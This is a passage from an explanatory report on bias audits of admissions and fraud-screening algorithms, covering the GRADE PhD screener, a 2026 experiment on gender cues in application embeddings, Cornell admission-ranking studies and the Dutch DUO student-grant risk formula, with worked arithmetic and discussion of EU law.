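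The developers also tested for bias by giving the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin as extra inputs. The model assigned all three a weight of zero, and the developers concluded that the department's decisions were "based on academic merit". Risto Miikkulainen repeated the argument to The Register, a technology news site, whose article *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that reviewers had not used these traits in making decisions.

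A zero weight is weaker evidence than this suggests. GRADE's training method keeps the model small by charging a price, usually written λ, for every unit of weight. The developers chose λ for the accuracy of its predictions, and the model gave weight to only 58 of its 427 inputs. For a yes-or-no input such as being a woman, the mathematics of the method gives a simple condition. The weight is zero whenever

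|women admitted − women expected to be admitted from the other inputs| ≤ λ

If λ is 5 and the model expects the committee to have admitted 42 women, but it admitted 38, the shortfall is 4 and gender gets no weight. Bias against small groups is even harder to detect. If 20 applicants belong to an ethnic group and the model expects three admissions, ethnicity gets no weight even if the committee rejected all 20, because the shortfall is only 3. Waters and Miikkulainen do not report the value of λ or the number of applicants in each group, so readers cannot tell how large a bias their test would have missed.

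The expected number can also be biased, since other inputs can act as proxies. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed in December 2020 suggested that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. It would then predict fewer admissions from them, and any shortfall of women or Black applicants against the expected number would shrink or disappear. The critics also pointed to recommendation letters, which are more likely to describe women as "caring" than "assertive". Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias then at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups.

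The university defended GRADE by saying that at least one faculty member looked at every application. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, answered that a low score would inevitably influence the reader. If he is right, readers agreed with GRADE partly because they had seen its scores. The developers expected to train later versions on the committee's new decisions, so the model could have learned from decisions that its own scores had influenced.

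The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 but announced this only on December 1, in a tweet posted while the developers were presenting the system at a Maryland event. The tweet cited the potential for bias in such systems. A later statement, which Texas Standard published in full, said changes in data and software had made GRADE hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but neither the tweet nor the statement mentions any measurement of bias.

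### When reading the weights is enough

The program at St George's seems to have worked by adding up points:

score = points for the rest of the application + 15 if the name is non-European + 3 if the applicant is a woman

In a score of this kind, each weight is the exact effect of changing one entry while the others stay the same, so an auditor needs no sample, later results or assumptions about confounders. The commission could therefore prove discrimination at St George's. Discrimination was also widespread at other universities, according to IEEE Spectrum, but they escaped the same scrutiny because their selectors had left no list of penalties to examine.

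The weights alone do not show how many people lost an interview. If the school had interviewed everyone who scored 30 or less, the 15-point penalty would have denied interviews to men who would otherwise have scored from 16 to 30, but a man who would have scored 10 would still have got one. Even without the two penalties, the scoring might be unfair, because other entries on the form might also favor one group.

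GRADE was still small enough to read, but its weights were harder to interpret. One of the most important inputs was the past admission record of the applicant's last university, expressed as a single number. Suppose the committee had rejected every applicant from a certain women's college. The weight on past admission records would look reasonable because it is the same for everyone, but the number entered for that college would penalize its applicants. To find the penalty, an auditor would have to check the values for more than 700 institutions. The letters are similarly hard to audit, because the model reduced their text to 50 numbers, each combining many words.

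In a model with thousands of inputs, a penalty can also be spread across many small weights. Ten entries that all indicate attendance at a women's college might each lower an applicant's score by 1.5 points, for the same total of 15. An auditor reading them one at a time could dismiss every one. If the model combines its inputs in more complicated ways, as a neural network does, the effect of an entry depends on the rest of the file, so no single weight describes it.

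Collier's test would still work on such a model if it had a field for sex, because the test only requires changing that entry and running the program again. Without that field, the auditor has to find and change every part of the application that reveals the applicant's sex.

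## A 2026 experiment on how gender reaches a model through application text

A language model can do most of the tedious work of finding and changing every sign of an applicant's sex in essays, letters and résumés. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used a language model this way to test admissions models on 1,112 applications to a large master's program in public policy. They trained the admissions models on scores to which they had added a known bias in favor of men, so they could measure how much of that bias each model reproduced.

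The applications come from the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20 points, with most between 10 and 17, and Isley and colleagues treat these scores as the applicants' true quality. The officers may have made mistakes or favored one group, but the experiment only needs a fixed standard to compare the models with. The researchers then created biased labels for training:

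label for a man = true score + Z

label for a woman = true score − Z

Z is a random number with a mean of b and a standard deviation of 1. If b is 1, men gain a point on average and women lose one, so a woman's label is on average 2 points below an equally good man's. The researchers tried values of b from 0 to 2.5.

### Gender in the text

The models had no field for gender, which a college probably could not lawfully use. Most of their inputs were text embeddings. An embedding program converts a document into a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. No single number stands for a quality a reader could name, such as "leadership" or "good at statistics". Isley and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding program and kept 250 numbers each for an applicant's résumé, essays, letters and transcripts, about 1,000 in all.

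The experiment used ridge regression to predict the labels from a weighted sum of these numbers. This method keeps the weights small but, unlike GRADE's training method, doesn't set them to zero, so a signal spread over hundreds of numbers can still affect the score.

Models predicted applicants' self-reported gender from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6%. This means there was a 99.6% chance that a randomly chosen man would get a higher "probably male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%.

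### The correspondence test as a formula

A high AUC shows that the inputs contain information about gender, but not how much gender changes an applicant's score. To measure that, Isley and colleagues made a male and a female version of every application. A language model marked the pronouns, titles, family words and gendered job names that referred to the applicant, then supplied alternatives for each. It also found counterparts for single-sex groups, so an Eagle Scout could become a Girl Scout Gold Award recipient. Another language model looked for anything the first had missed, and the researchers checked the remaining problem files by hand.

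For names, they drew on past applicants of the appropriate gender from the same country, so that a new name did not also suggest a new nationality. They left alone interests and professions that are merely more common in one sex, such as nursing and engineering. The bias of a model is then:

bias = average of (score of the male version − score of the female version)

A positive figure means that the model favors men. Isley and colleagues prove that this bias has two parts. Suppose the embeddings of an application imply a probability π that the applicant is a man. The researchers added b on average to men's labels and subtracted b from women's, so the best prediction of the added amount is:

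b × π − b × (1 − π) = 2bπ − b

Switching an application from the female to the male version raises π, and the prediction rises by 2b times that increase. The rest of the bias is whatever the model would have shown if its labels had been the true scores:

bias = baseline bias + 2b × average increase in π

In these applications, the baseline bias was −0.67 points and the average increase in π was 0.912. For b = 1, the bias is −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favor of men. The table gives the formula's results for other values.

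| b | Gap between the labels of equally good men and women | Bias of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | +1.15 |
| 2.5 | 5 | +3.89 |

The bias that Isley and colleagues measured with the altered applications matched the formula almost exactly. They also simulated a college that admits the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As b rose, women's share of the admitted class fell steeply, to nearly zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class fell too, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

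The formula holds exactly only if the advantage depends on gender alone. Real selectors might, for example, discount only women's mathematics grades, so the bias would vary with the application. It would still depend on how much the inputs reveal gender.

### A biased model from unbiased scores

Surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that the model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version even with no bias added to the labels.

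Isley and colleagues explain this as omitted variable bias, the problem that divided the experts in the Harvard case. Suppose officers give 2 points for public service, which 60% of women and 30% of men have done, and the embeddings don't capture public service but reveal gender perfectly. Women then earn an average of 1.2 points for service and men earn 0.6, so a model trained on the true scores will add 0.6 points to any application that looks like a woman's. The correspondence test would show a bias of −0.6, even though the officers gave no weight to gender.

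For a linear model, the general formula is a sum over all the inputs:

bias = sum of (average change in the input when the application becomes male × weight of the input)

An input contributes to the bias only if it both changes with the gender cues and helps predict the score. In an embedding, such inputs can stand in for qualifications that were lost when the program compressed a whole transcript into 250 numbers.

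To check the explanation, the researchers trained a model on the embeddings and 396 specific measures of each application, including detailed academic records. Its baseline bias was close to zero, which suggests that the officers' scores were not biased against men. This is better evidence than adjusting for Harvard's personal rating, because the admissions officers did not produce the added measures and so could not bias them. Asking officers to score the altered applications would have been a more direct test.

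An audit of a model can therefore misreport the bias of the decisions it was trained on. At b = 0, an auditor would find a penalty against men that the decisions did not contain. At b = 0.37, women's labels are about 0.7 points below those of equally good men, but the two parts of the bias cancel and the model passes the test. This would hurt women, because the bias in the labels cancels the credit that stood in for their omitted qualifications. Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted information might also explain why an Amazon hiring program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which most people blamed on biased hiring records.

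### Removing gender from the inputs

One remedy, orthogonalization, transforms the embeddings until they are statistically independent of gender. Any model that uses them must then admit men and women at the same rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women compete for 500 places, and 200 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. The model would have to admit 250 of each, so at least 50 qualified women would lose their places to unqualified men. Isley and colleagues rejected the method for this theoretical reason, without testing it. They add that it might count as illegal gender balancing. In practice, the method may remove only some of the information about gender, but even that moves the results toward equal admission rates.

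Redaction deletes the cues before the program creates the embeddings, changing "she" to "they" and replacing names with placeholders. The male and female versions of an application become identical, so the model's bias in the correspondence test must be zero. However, a model could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.2%, because men and women differ in what they write about and what they have done. If half the applicants are women and the gender predictions follow normal curves, this AUC implies that about 30% of the gap in the labels would remain between men's and women's average scores. The correspondence test can't detect this remaining gap because it changes only the cues that redaction has already deleted.

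Marginalization leaves the text alone. The model scores each application once as a man's and once as a woman's, and the college uses a weighted average of the two:

new score = w × score of the male version + (1 − w) × score of the female version

This also guarantees a bias of zero in the test, but it removes the part of the gender difference that reflected real qualifications. In the public service example, with w at one half, every applicant would get 0.9 points for service, which is 0.3 less than women had earned on average and 0.3 more than men had. In the experiment, marginalization generally did better than redaction, but it admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the remedy Isley and colleagues propose.

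### Scoring applications against a rubric

The researchers propose replacing the embeddings with features that admissions staff consider relevant. They worked with the program's staff to define 396 measures. Of these, 335 cover the applicant's academic record, such as the grade in microeconomics. Another 39 cover recommendation letters, 14 cover essays and 8 cover work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on each measure.

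Models trained on these measures had almost no bias in the correspondence test at any value of b. They also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. The models that used embeddings predicted the biased labels better, but the rubric models predicted the true scores better. A college that judged the models by their agreement with past decisions, as St George's judged its program, would choose the embedding models and get worse predictions of the true scores.

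The experiment's design somewhat favors the rubric. The officers scored applications through a structured process, and the researchers built the rubric from the officers' criteria, so it covers nearly everything that went into the "true" scores. The rubric's advantage might be smaller at a college whose readers rely on qualities that nobody has written down.

There is some evidence that such measures also predict how students perform. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, extracted 396 measures from 13,092 applications to a public policy master's program. Past grades and the strength of the applicant's earlier university explained about 18% of the variation in first-semester economics and statistics grades, and adding the detailed measures raised this to about 24%. Only 2,159 of the applicants had enrolled, so the researchers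 estimated the grades of the rest.

Building a rubric takes considerable time and expertise, and it does not remove every effect of biased labels. Suppose the rubric records public service, which is still worth 2 points and more common among women. If b is 1 and service is unrelated to the other measures, a model trained on the biased labels will give it only about 1.4 points, because most applicants with service are women whose labels are too low. Women would lose more than men, but the correspondence test would not detect this. Isley and colleagues acknowledge the risk, though in their data the share of women admitted by the rubric models stayed stable even when the labels were heavily biased.

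### Removing race and gender from models of past admissions

No college would defend the bias that Isley and colleagues added to their labels, but some group differences in real admissions records were deliberate, because US colleges could consider race until 2023. A model trained on those decisions learns the preference, and how much of it remains without the race field depends on how well the other inputs predict race.

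In three studies, overlapping teams, mostly at Cornell University, trained models to predict admission to a selective US institution and used the predictions to choose which applications staff would read first. People still made the admissions decisions. The teams counted Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants as under-represented minorities.

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, used 13,248 applications from 2019–20. The college had used test scores to place 57% of applicants in a "top" pool. The researchers built a pool of the same size from the model's predictions, without the required test scores. They then removed race, gender and other background fields, such as family income, parental education and region, from the model. They compared the pools on 2,650 applications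 not used in training.

| Group of applicants | Share of all admitted students it contains | Under-represented minorities | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100% | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| Top pool by test scores | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| Top pool by model, all background fields | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Top pool by model, no background fields | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |
| Admitted class | 100% | 26.9% | 45.3% |

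Removing the background fields lowers the share of women who reach the pool from 78% to 61% and raises the share of other applicants from 48% to 55%. The share of under-represented minorities who reach it falls from 89% to 57%, the same as for applicants overall. Legacy applicants make up 5.0% of the pool with or without those fields. The researchers did not remove legacy status, which mostly helped white applicants in Grossman and colleagues' data.

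The inputs in this study contained fewer proxies than the embeddings did. They left out names, addresses, high schools and recommendation letters, so there were no pronouns to infer gender from. Lee, Thymes and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing*, added text to see whether it would make up for the missing fields. They used 14,915 applications from 2022–23 and summarized the essays and letters by word frequencies and topics, which lose much more information than embeddings do.

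Removing only race and gender lowered the AUC for predicting admission from 0.884 to 0.809. In the top tenth of the ranking, the share of under-represented minorities fell from 64.2% to 16.1%, while the share of women barely changed, from 46.8% to 45.8%. Adding all the application text raised the minority share only to 21.4%, although one essay prompt invited applicants to write about their identity.

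Adding recommendation letters alone raised the share of women in the top tenth to 57.5%. The researchers presume that pronouns in the letters were responsible, but the share was only 46.8% with a model that used the actual gender field. That model also used race, so the comparison isn't exact, but pronouns are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The letters did not help the model identify applicants the college had admitted, who made up 16.1% of the top tenth with the letters and 19.1% without them.

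### Did the top-ranked applicants become stronger?

*Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024), the largest of the three studies, covers 59,833 applications to an engineering-focused university. The researchers trained models on three years of decisions and ranked the 15,540 applicants of 2022–23, of whom the university admitted 5%. The table describes the top fifth of each ranking.

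| Fields removed from the model | Under-represented minorities | First-generation | Low-income | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% | 31% | 47% |
| Race and ethnicity | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Everything applicants can't control, such as race, sex and family background | 15% | 11% | 16% | 46% |
| Intended major | 52% | 29% | 32% | 46% |

Under-represented minorities made up 16% of all applicants and 51% of those admitted. By the published figures, removing race cuts their chance of reaching the top fifth from about 65% to about 25% and raises everyone else's from about 11% to 19%. Minority applicants still had a higher selection rate without the race fields, which could reflect proxies for race or other qualities the university valued. Removing the intended major, which also matters to admissions, hardly changed the minority share.

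Lee, Harvey and colleagues judge academic merit partly by test scores. When they removed race, the average percentile among applicants in the top fifth who had submitted scores rose from 97.0 to 97.8, which they equate to the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. The increase is statistically significant, but they call it too small to be meaningful.

The average understates the difference in test scores between the applicants who entered the top fifth and those who left it. At least a third of the places went to different applicants, since the minority share fell by 33 points. If exactly a third did, and both groups were equally likely to submit scores, the applicants who entered scored about 2.4 percentiles higher than those they replaced, or roughly 50 to 60 SAT points at this level. About a third of recent applicants submitted no scores, so the true difference could be larger or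 smaller.

The experiment's other measure of merit, the share of top-ranked applicants whom the university had admitted or waitlisted, rose slightly from 47% to 49%. The waitlist was three times as large as the admitted group, so counting it matters. The study by Lee, Thymes and colleagues counted only admitted applicants, whose share of the top tenth fell from 29.1% to 19.1% when the researchers removed race and gender. Both measures use past decisions as the standard, and neither study followed students into college to see who did well.

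The models can only predict changes in the order in which staff read applications. The researchers assume that this order affects admissions because a class may fill up before staff reach the later files, but they could not measure the effect. Enrollment has since moved in the predicted direction. FutureEd's *Affirmative Action Ban Reduces Minority Student Enrollment at Top Universities* summarizes a study of more than 12 million students who finished high school from 2021 to 2024. The study found that the 2023 ruling made high-achieving minority students less likely to enroll at highly selective colleges. Colleges and applicants may also have changed their behavior after the ruling, so the drop doesn't test the ranking models on their own.

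Removing race also made individual results less stable. Lee, Harvey and colleagues retrained each model 1,000 times on random samples of the same past applications and checked how often an applicant landed in the top fifth. For M models, of which M₁ put the applicant in the top fifth and M₀ did not, they calculated:

self-consistency = 1 − 2M₀M₁ ÷ [M(M − 1)]

A result counted as consistent if two of the models had at least a 0.95 chance of agreeing about the applicant, which requires about 975 of the 1,000 models to agree. With race included, 9% of applicants were consistently in the top fifth, 60% were consistently outside it, and the other 31% could be in or out depending on the model. Without race, the figures were 5%, 53% and 42%. Under either policy, more than half the places in the top fifth went to applicants who might have missed it if the university had trained the same model on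 a different sample of its own records.

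## Dutch student grant checks: neutral criteria that tracked migration background

The admission models in the Cornell studies had many inputs that could carry information about race, but even three main inputs can do this. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency, DUO, used a formula to help decide which students to check for misuse of a grant for those living away from their parents. The main inputs were students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. The formula did not use ethnicity or birthplace. In 2014 it still rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and DUO selected them for checks about six times as often.

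### The score and the home visit

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the complete scoring rules:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ combines age and distance. It ranges from 5 points for students aged 25 or over who live more than 50 km from their parents to 120 points for those aged 18 or under who live in the same postcode area as their parents. R₃ adds at most 30 points for some older students who have been registered at the same address for several years.

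A score of 80 or more meant very high risk, 60 to 79 high, 40 to 59 medium, 20 to 39 low and 1 to 19 very low. For example, a 20-year-old who lives 3 km from her parents has an R₂ of 75 and an R₃ of 0. She scores 90 (very high) at the lowest vocational levels and 60 (high) at university. If she lived 30 km away, she would score 30 and 20, both low. If DUO did not know how far a student lived from their parents, it gave them a score of zero and classed their risk as unknown.

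The formula only ranked students. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing Bias", 2024), a report that DUO commissioned from the Dutch NGO Algorithm Audit, says that staff then received a list for each region and worked down it from the highest score. They skipped some students altogether, including couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had stopped checking student houses after it investigated 366 residents in Groningen in 2013 and found little misuse.

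Staff could also pick students out of list order if their living situation looked unusual. Their instructions were to look for students registered near their parents, with a family with small children, or at an address with less than 12 square meters per resident. Outside investigators then visited the students' homes, and DUO used their reports to decide whether a student had misused the grant. If so, it could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

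Distance therefore counted twice, in the score and in the instructions. In 2014, students living in the same postcode area as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but staff selected them for home visits at 8.3 times the average rate.

### How auditors obtained the missing data

DUO had no records of students' migration background. Journalists published the first figures in June 2023, reporting that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. The figures covered only students who had found a lawyer, so they could not show how DUO treated grant recipients as a whole.

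The education ministry commissioned a separate review from the consultancy PwC, *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs* ("Investigation into Misuse of the Living-Away Grant"), which used figures on the residents of each postcode area. PwC found it likely that DUO had checked students from neighborhoods with many residents of migrant origin more often than their risk scores would predict. Algorithm Audit had considered the same method and rejected it, because the share of people with a migration background may differ greatly between a neighborhood's residents and its students on this grant.

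In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied counts by origin for each group of students that the auditors asked about. The counts were rounded to the nearest ten and did not reveal any individual's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used them to follow the grant recipients of February 2014 through the process. It classifies students as having a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

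| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high or very high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Checked, with a known outcome | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Checked and found to be using the grant lawfully | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Checked and found to be misusing it | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found nothing wrong. Students who objected to a finding of misuse succeeded equally often whatever their origin, but 85% of those who objected in 2014 had a non-European background.

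### The staff's choices widened the gap

The published counts can also help separate the effect of the formula from that of the staff. If staff had made the same number of checks in each of three broad groups (high risk, lower risk and unknown) but chosen students at random within them, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely as other students to be checked. They were actually about six times as likely, so most of the gap arose after the formula was applied.

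This calculation may understate the formula's role, because staff started with the highest scores. In the very high category, 43.5% of students had a non-European migration background, compared with 31.2% in the high category. But among the high-risk students whom staff selected, the share was 73.9%.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were biased, but it did not investigate how the manual stage had produced the gap. The instructions to skip student houses and target students who lived with relatives may explain part of it, since both could shift checks towards students from migrant families. The lists also showed students' names. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that people involved already knew in 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. These possible causes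 were not part of the formula, so an auditor who read only the formula would have missed them.

### How each criterion acted as a proxy

Type of education was the criterion most closely linked to origin. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Multiplying the points of students at the lowest vocational levels by 1.2 and those of university students by 0.8 therefore raised the scores of students with a non-European background relative to others.

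The distance criterion also tracked migration background. Among students who lived within a kilometer of their parents but in a different postcode area, more than 42% had a non-European background. The share fell steadily with distance, to 11.1% among those who lived over 50 km away. At the lowest vocational levels, however, it barely changed, from 57.5% close to home to 53.5% far away, so distance added little information about background beyond education level.

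Age lowered the average score of students with a non-European background, because the formula gave younger students more points and this group made up 43.2% of recipients aged 25 or over, about twice its overall share. The effect was too small to cancel out those of education and distance. An auditor who checked only whether each criterion was associated with origin would have flagged all three without noticing that age narrowed the gap.

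The unknown category also hid part of the formula's effect. Students who had migrated from outside Europe, some of them refugees, often scored zero because DUO did not know their parents' address. Dutch-born children of non-European migrants usually had parents at a known address nearby. These students made up 12.5% of grant recipients but 32.5% of the very high category.

By 2019 this effect was large enough to reverse the comparison. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk rating, so an audit of overall rates would have passed the formula. But the published counts imply that, among students whose distance DUO knew, 48% of those with a non-European background had a high-risk rating, compared with 34% of the others. That year, staff selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students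 of Dutch origin.

### When a neutral criterion is unlawful

European law calls a case like this indirect discrimination, which means that a rule or practice is neutral on its face but puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on Spanish pension rules that treated part-time workers worse. Because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, the court found indirect sex discrimination.

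Unequal rates alone do not settle such a case. The organization can defend the practice with an objective justification, which means showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Preventing misuse of grants is clearly a legitimate aim, so the dispute is over the means. DUO would have to show that its criteria identified misuse and that it could not have achieved the same aim with less burden on one group.

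The record of how DUO built the formula offers little support for such a defense. Algorithm Audit traced the criteria to workshops in 2010, where officials relied on experience and common sense. DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students, but no document explains how it chose those students. If they came from earlier checks in which staff preferred to select people with certain surnames, the weights would reflect that preference, much as the program at St George's reproduced the habits of its selectors.

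After a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO re-examined the formula but checked only for direct discrimination, meaning the use of a protected attribute itself, and found none. The criteria had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists, lawyers or government auditors had warned DUO about possible bias in them before the 2023 reporting.

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, had DUO stop using the formula in June 2023. In March 2024 he concluded from PwC's review that the checks had involved indirect discrimination, and he apologized on behalf of the cabinet. When the Statistics Netherlands figures arrived in May, he told parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The government announced a €61 million compensation plan.

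In a report that DataGuidance's *Netherlands* dates to November 11, 2024, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the authority reasoned that the criteria had no objective justification, so the formula discriminated indirectly, which made DUO's processing of the students' data unlawful.

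### Why detected misuse is not a justification

DUO could defend its extra checks on students with a non-European background by citing its results. In 2014, it found misuse in 38.9% of its checks, compared with 3.6% in a random sample of recipients. Of the students it caught, 86.3% had a non-European background.

The second argument is circular. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and 4% of each group misuse the grant. An agency checks 1,000 randomly chosen students from group A and 100 from group B, and its investigators make no mistakes. It will find about 40 cases in A and 4 in B, so group A will account for 91% of detected misuse even though both groups misuse the grant at the same rate. If the agency uses those results to set next year's weights, it will check group A even more.

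More frequent checks explain only part of the difference between groups in DUO's figures. By the published counts, DUO found misuse among about 2% of all recipients with a non-European background and 0.09% of other recipients, a ratio of about 22. More frequent checks account for a factor of about 6, and the remaining factor of 3.6 comes from the outcomes of the checks. Among cases with a known outcome, checks found misuse in 60% of those involving students with a non-European background and 17% of the others. Checking a group more often does not by itself raise the share of its checks that find misuse, although Algorithm Audit attributes the group's large share of detected misuse mostly to excessive checking.

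A real difference in misuse could explain the gap in outcomes. So could the way staff chose students, if the signs they looked for predicted misuse better in one group than in the other. The visits may also have been biased, which would make the recorded outcome a biased label. According to Erasmus Magazine, DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in the outside investigators' reports, and journalists found serious problems with the visits and with interviews of neighbors. Becker's test treats a higher success rate as a sign of a stricter standard, so it would imply that DUO had demanded more evidence before checking students with a non-European background, which is hard to believe given the selection figures.

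Most misuse also went undetected. If the random sample's rate of 3.6% held for all recipients, about 9,000 were misusing the grant in 2014, and the checks caught 1,240. Nobody knows the migration background of the others, so even if every finding of misuse was correct, students with a non-European background could have made up from 12% to 98% of all those misusing the grant.

### What the random samples add

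A random sample avoids the circularity, because neither the formula nor the staff influences who is in it. DUO and government auditors drew one in 2014 and another in 2017 to estimate total misuse, and Algorithm Audit later used the results to test the criteria. The 2017 sample contains only vocational students, because students who started higher education from 2015 onward no longer received the grant. The table combines some of Algorithm Audit's categories.

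| Students in the sample | Misuse, 2014 | Misuse, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high risk | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
| All other risk categories | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |
| Up to 1 km from parents, different postcode area | 5 of 21 (23.8%) | 0 of 24 |
| More than 50 km from parents | 0 of 137 | 1 of 45 (2.2%) |
| Aged 20 or under | 1 of 139 (0.7%) | 7 of 129 (5.4%) |
| Aged 21 or over | 13 of 248 (5.2%) | 4 of 164 (2.4%) |
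| Vocational education | 5 of 68 (7.4%) | 11 of 293 (3.8%) |
| Higher professional education or university | 9 of 319 (2.8%) | none in sample |

In 2014, misuse was almost seven times as common among students rated high-risk as among the rest, a statistically significant difference. The formula therefore had some predictive value, which seems to have come from distance. Misuse rose with age in the 2014 sample but fell with age in the 2017 sample, and only one of the six comparisons between education levels was significant. Algorithm Audit concluded that the samples supported some of the distance categories but not the use of education or age. The samples also gave no reason to prefer six risk categories to two, high and low.

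In the 2017 results, students with a high-risk rating misused the grant less often than others, though the difference could be due to chance. When Algorithm Audit looked only at the vocational students in the 2014 sample, the differences by distance were no longer significant. After 2015 nearly all the students DUO checked were in vocational education, so it was applying the formula mainly to the students for whom the evidence was weakest. DUO had considered changing the formula in 2015 but left it unchanged.

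Both samples are too small to show whether misuse differs by migration background, since together they contain only 25 cases of misuse. If the true rates were 6% for students with a non-European background and 3% for everyone else, an auditor would need a random sample of about 2,600 recipients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DUO made 3,179 checks in 2014, so a sample of that size would have taken most of a year's capacity. After the minister suspended the formula, DUO chose its home visits at random, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Random visits can gradually provide the missing evidence if investigators treat every household alike.

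### Testing for a proxy without the protected attribute

An auditor cannot test whether a criterion is a proxy for a protected attribute without data on that attribute. Organizations in the EU often have no data on ethnicity, religion or health, because the GDPR restricts its collection. Gender and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a European university can usually compare its decisions for men and women but may not have the records to compare them for ethnic groups.

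Holstege and colleagues tested a tool meant for this situation. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the high-risk ratings vary most, grouping students who resemble each other in education, age and distance. The researchers kept back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences between clusters were real. For 2014 the tool produced three clusters:

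| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The tool never used the last column. The researchers estimated it afterwards from the Statistics Netherlands counts, to see whether the clusters matched the groups that the earlier audit had found to be disadvantaged.

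The match is encouraging, but the first two columns would look much the same for a harmless rule, because the tool formed its clusters from the three characteristics that determine the score and so was bound to find clusters with very different ratings. It would have singled out vocational students even if they had been no more likely than others to have migrant parents. Only the outside data connected the third cluster to migration background. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who can ask which groups a cluster might represent.

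Group counts from a statistics office are the better solution where they are available, because they let an auditor test for a proxy without giving the agency a file on each student's origin. But the auditor has to decide in advance which combinations of variables to request. Algorithm Audit asked for 1,401 groups and still could not separate vocational students from the rest at every stage in 2019.

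### What the EU AI Act changes

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Holstege and colleagues warn that it remains legally uncertain how this exception fits with the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them, so an auditor needs to check the amended wording before relying on the 2024 text.

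The EU AI Act classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding on admission, assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring students for cheating during tests. Providers of these systems will have to examine their training data for possible biases and keep technical documentation, among other duties. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported.

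The AI Act might not cover DUO's formula even then. Holstege and colleagues list the Act among the laws that prohibit this kind of risk profiling, but its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and Algorithm Audit states that DUO did not use AI. Equal treatment law and the GDPR apply whether or not a system uses AI, and the data protection authority found DUO's formula unlawful under the GDPR alone.

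## Danish university admissions: testing predictions against later results

DUO's figures on misuse depended on whom its staff chose to check and what investigators reported. Denmark's national registers record whether each student admitted to higher education finished the degree. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* to compare the country's admission rankings with models that predict completion.

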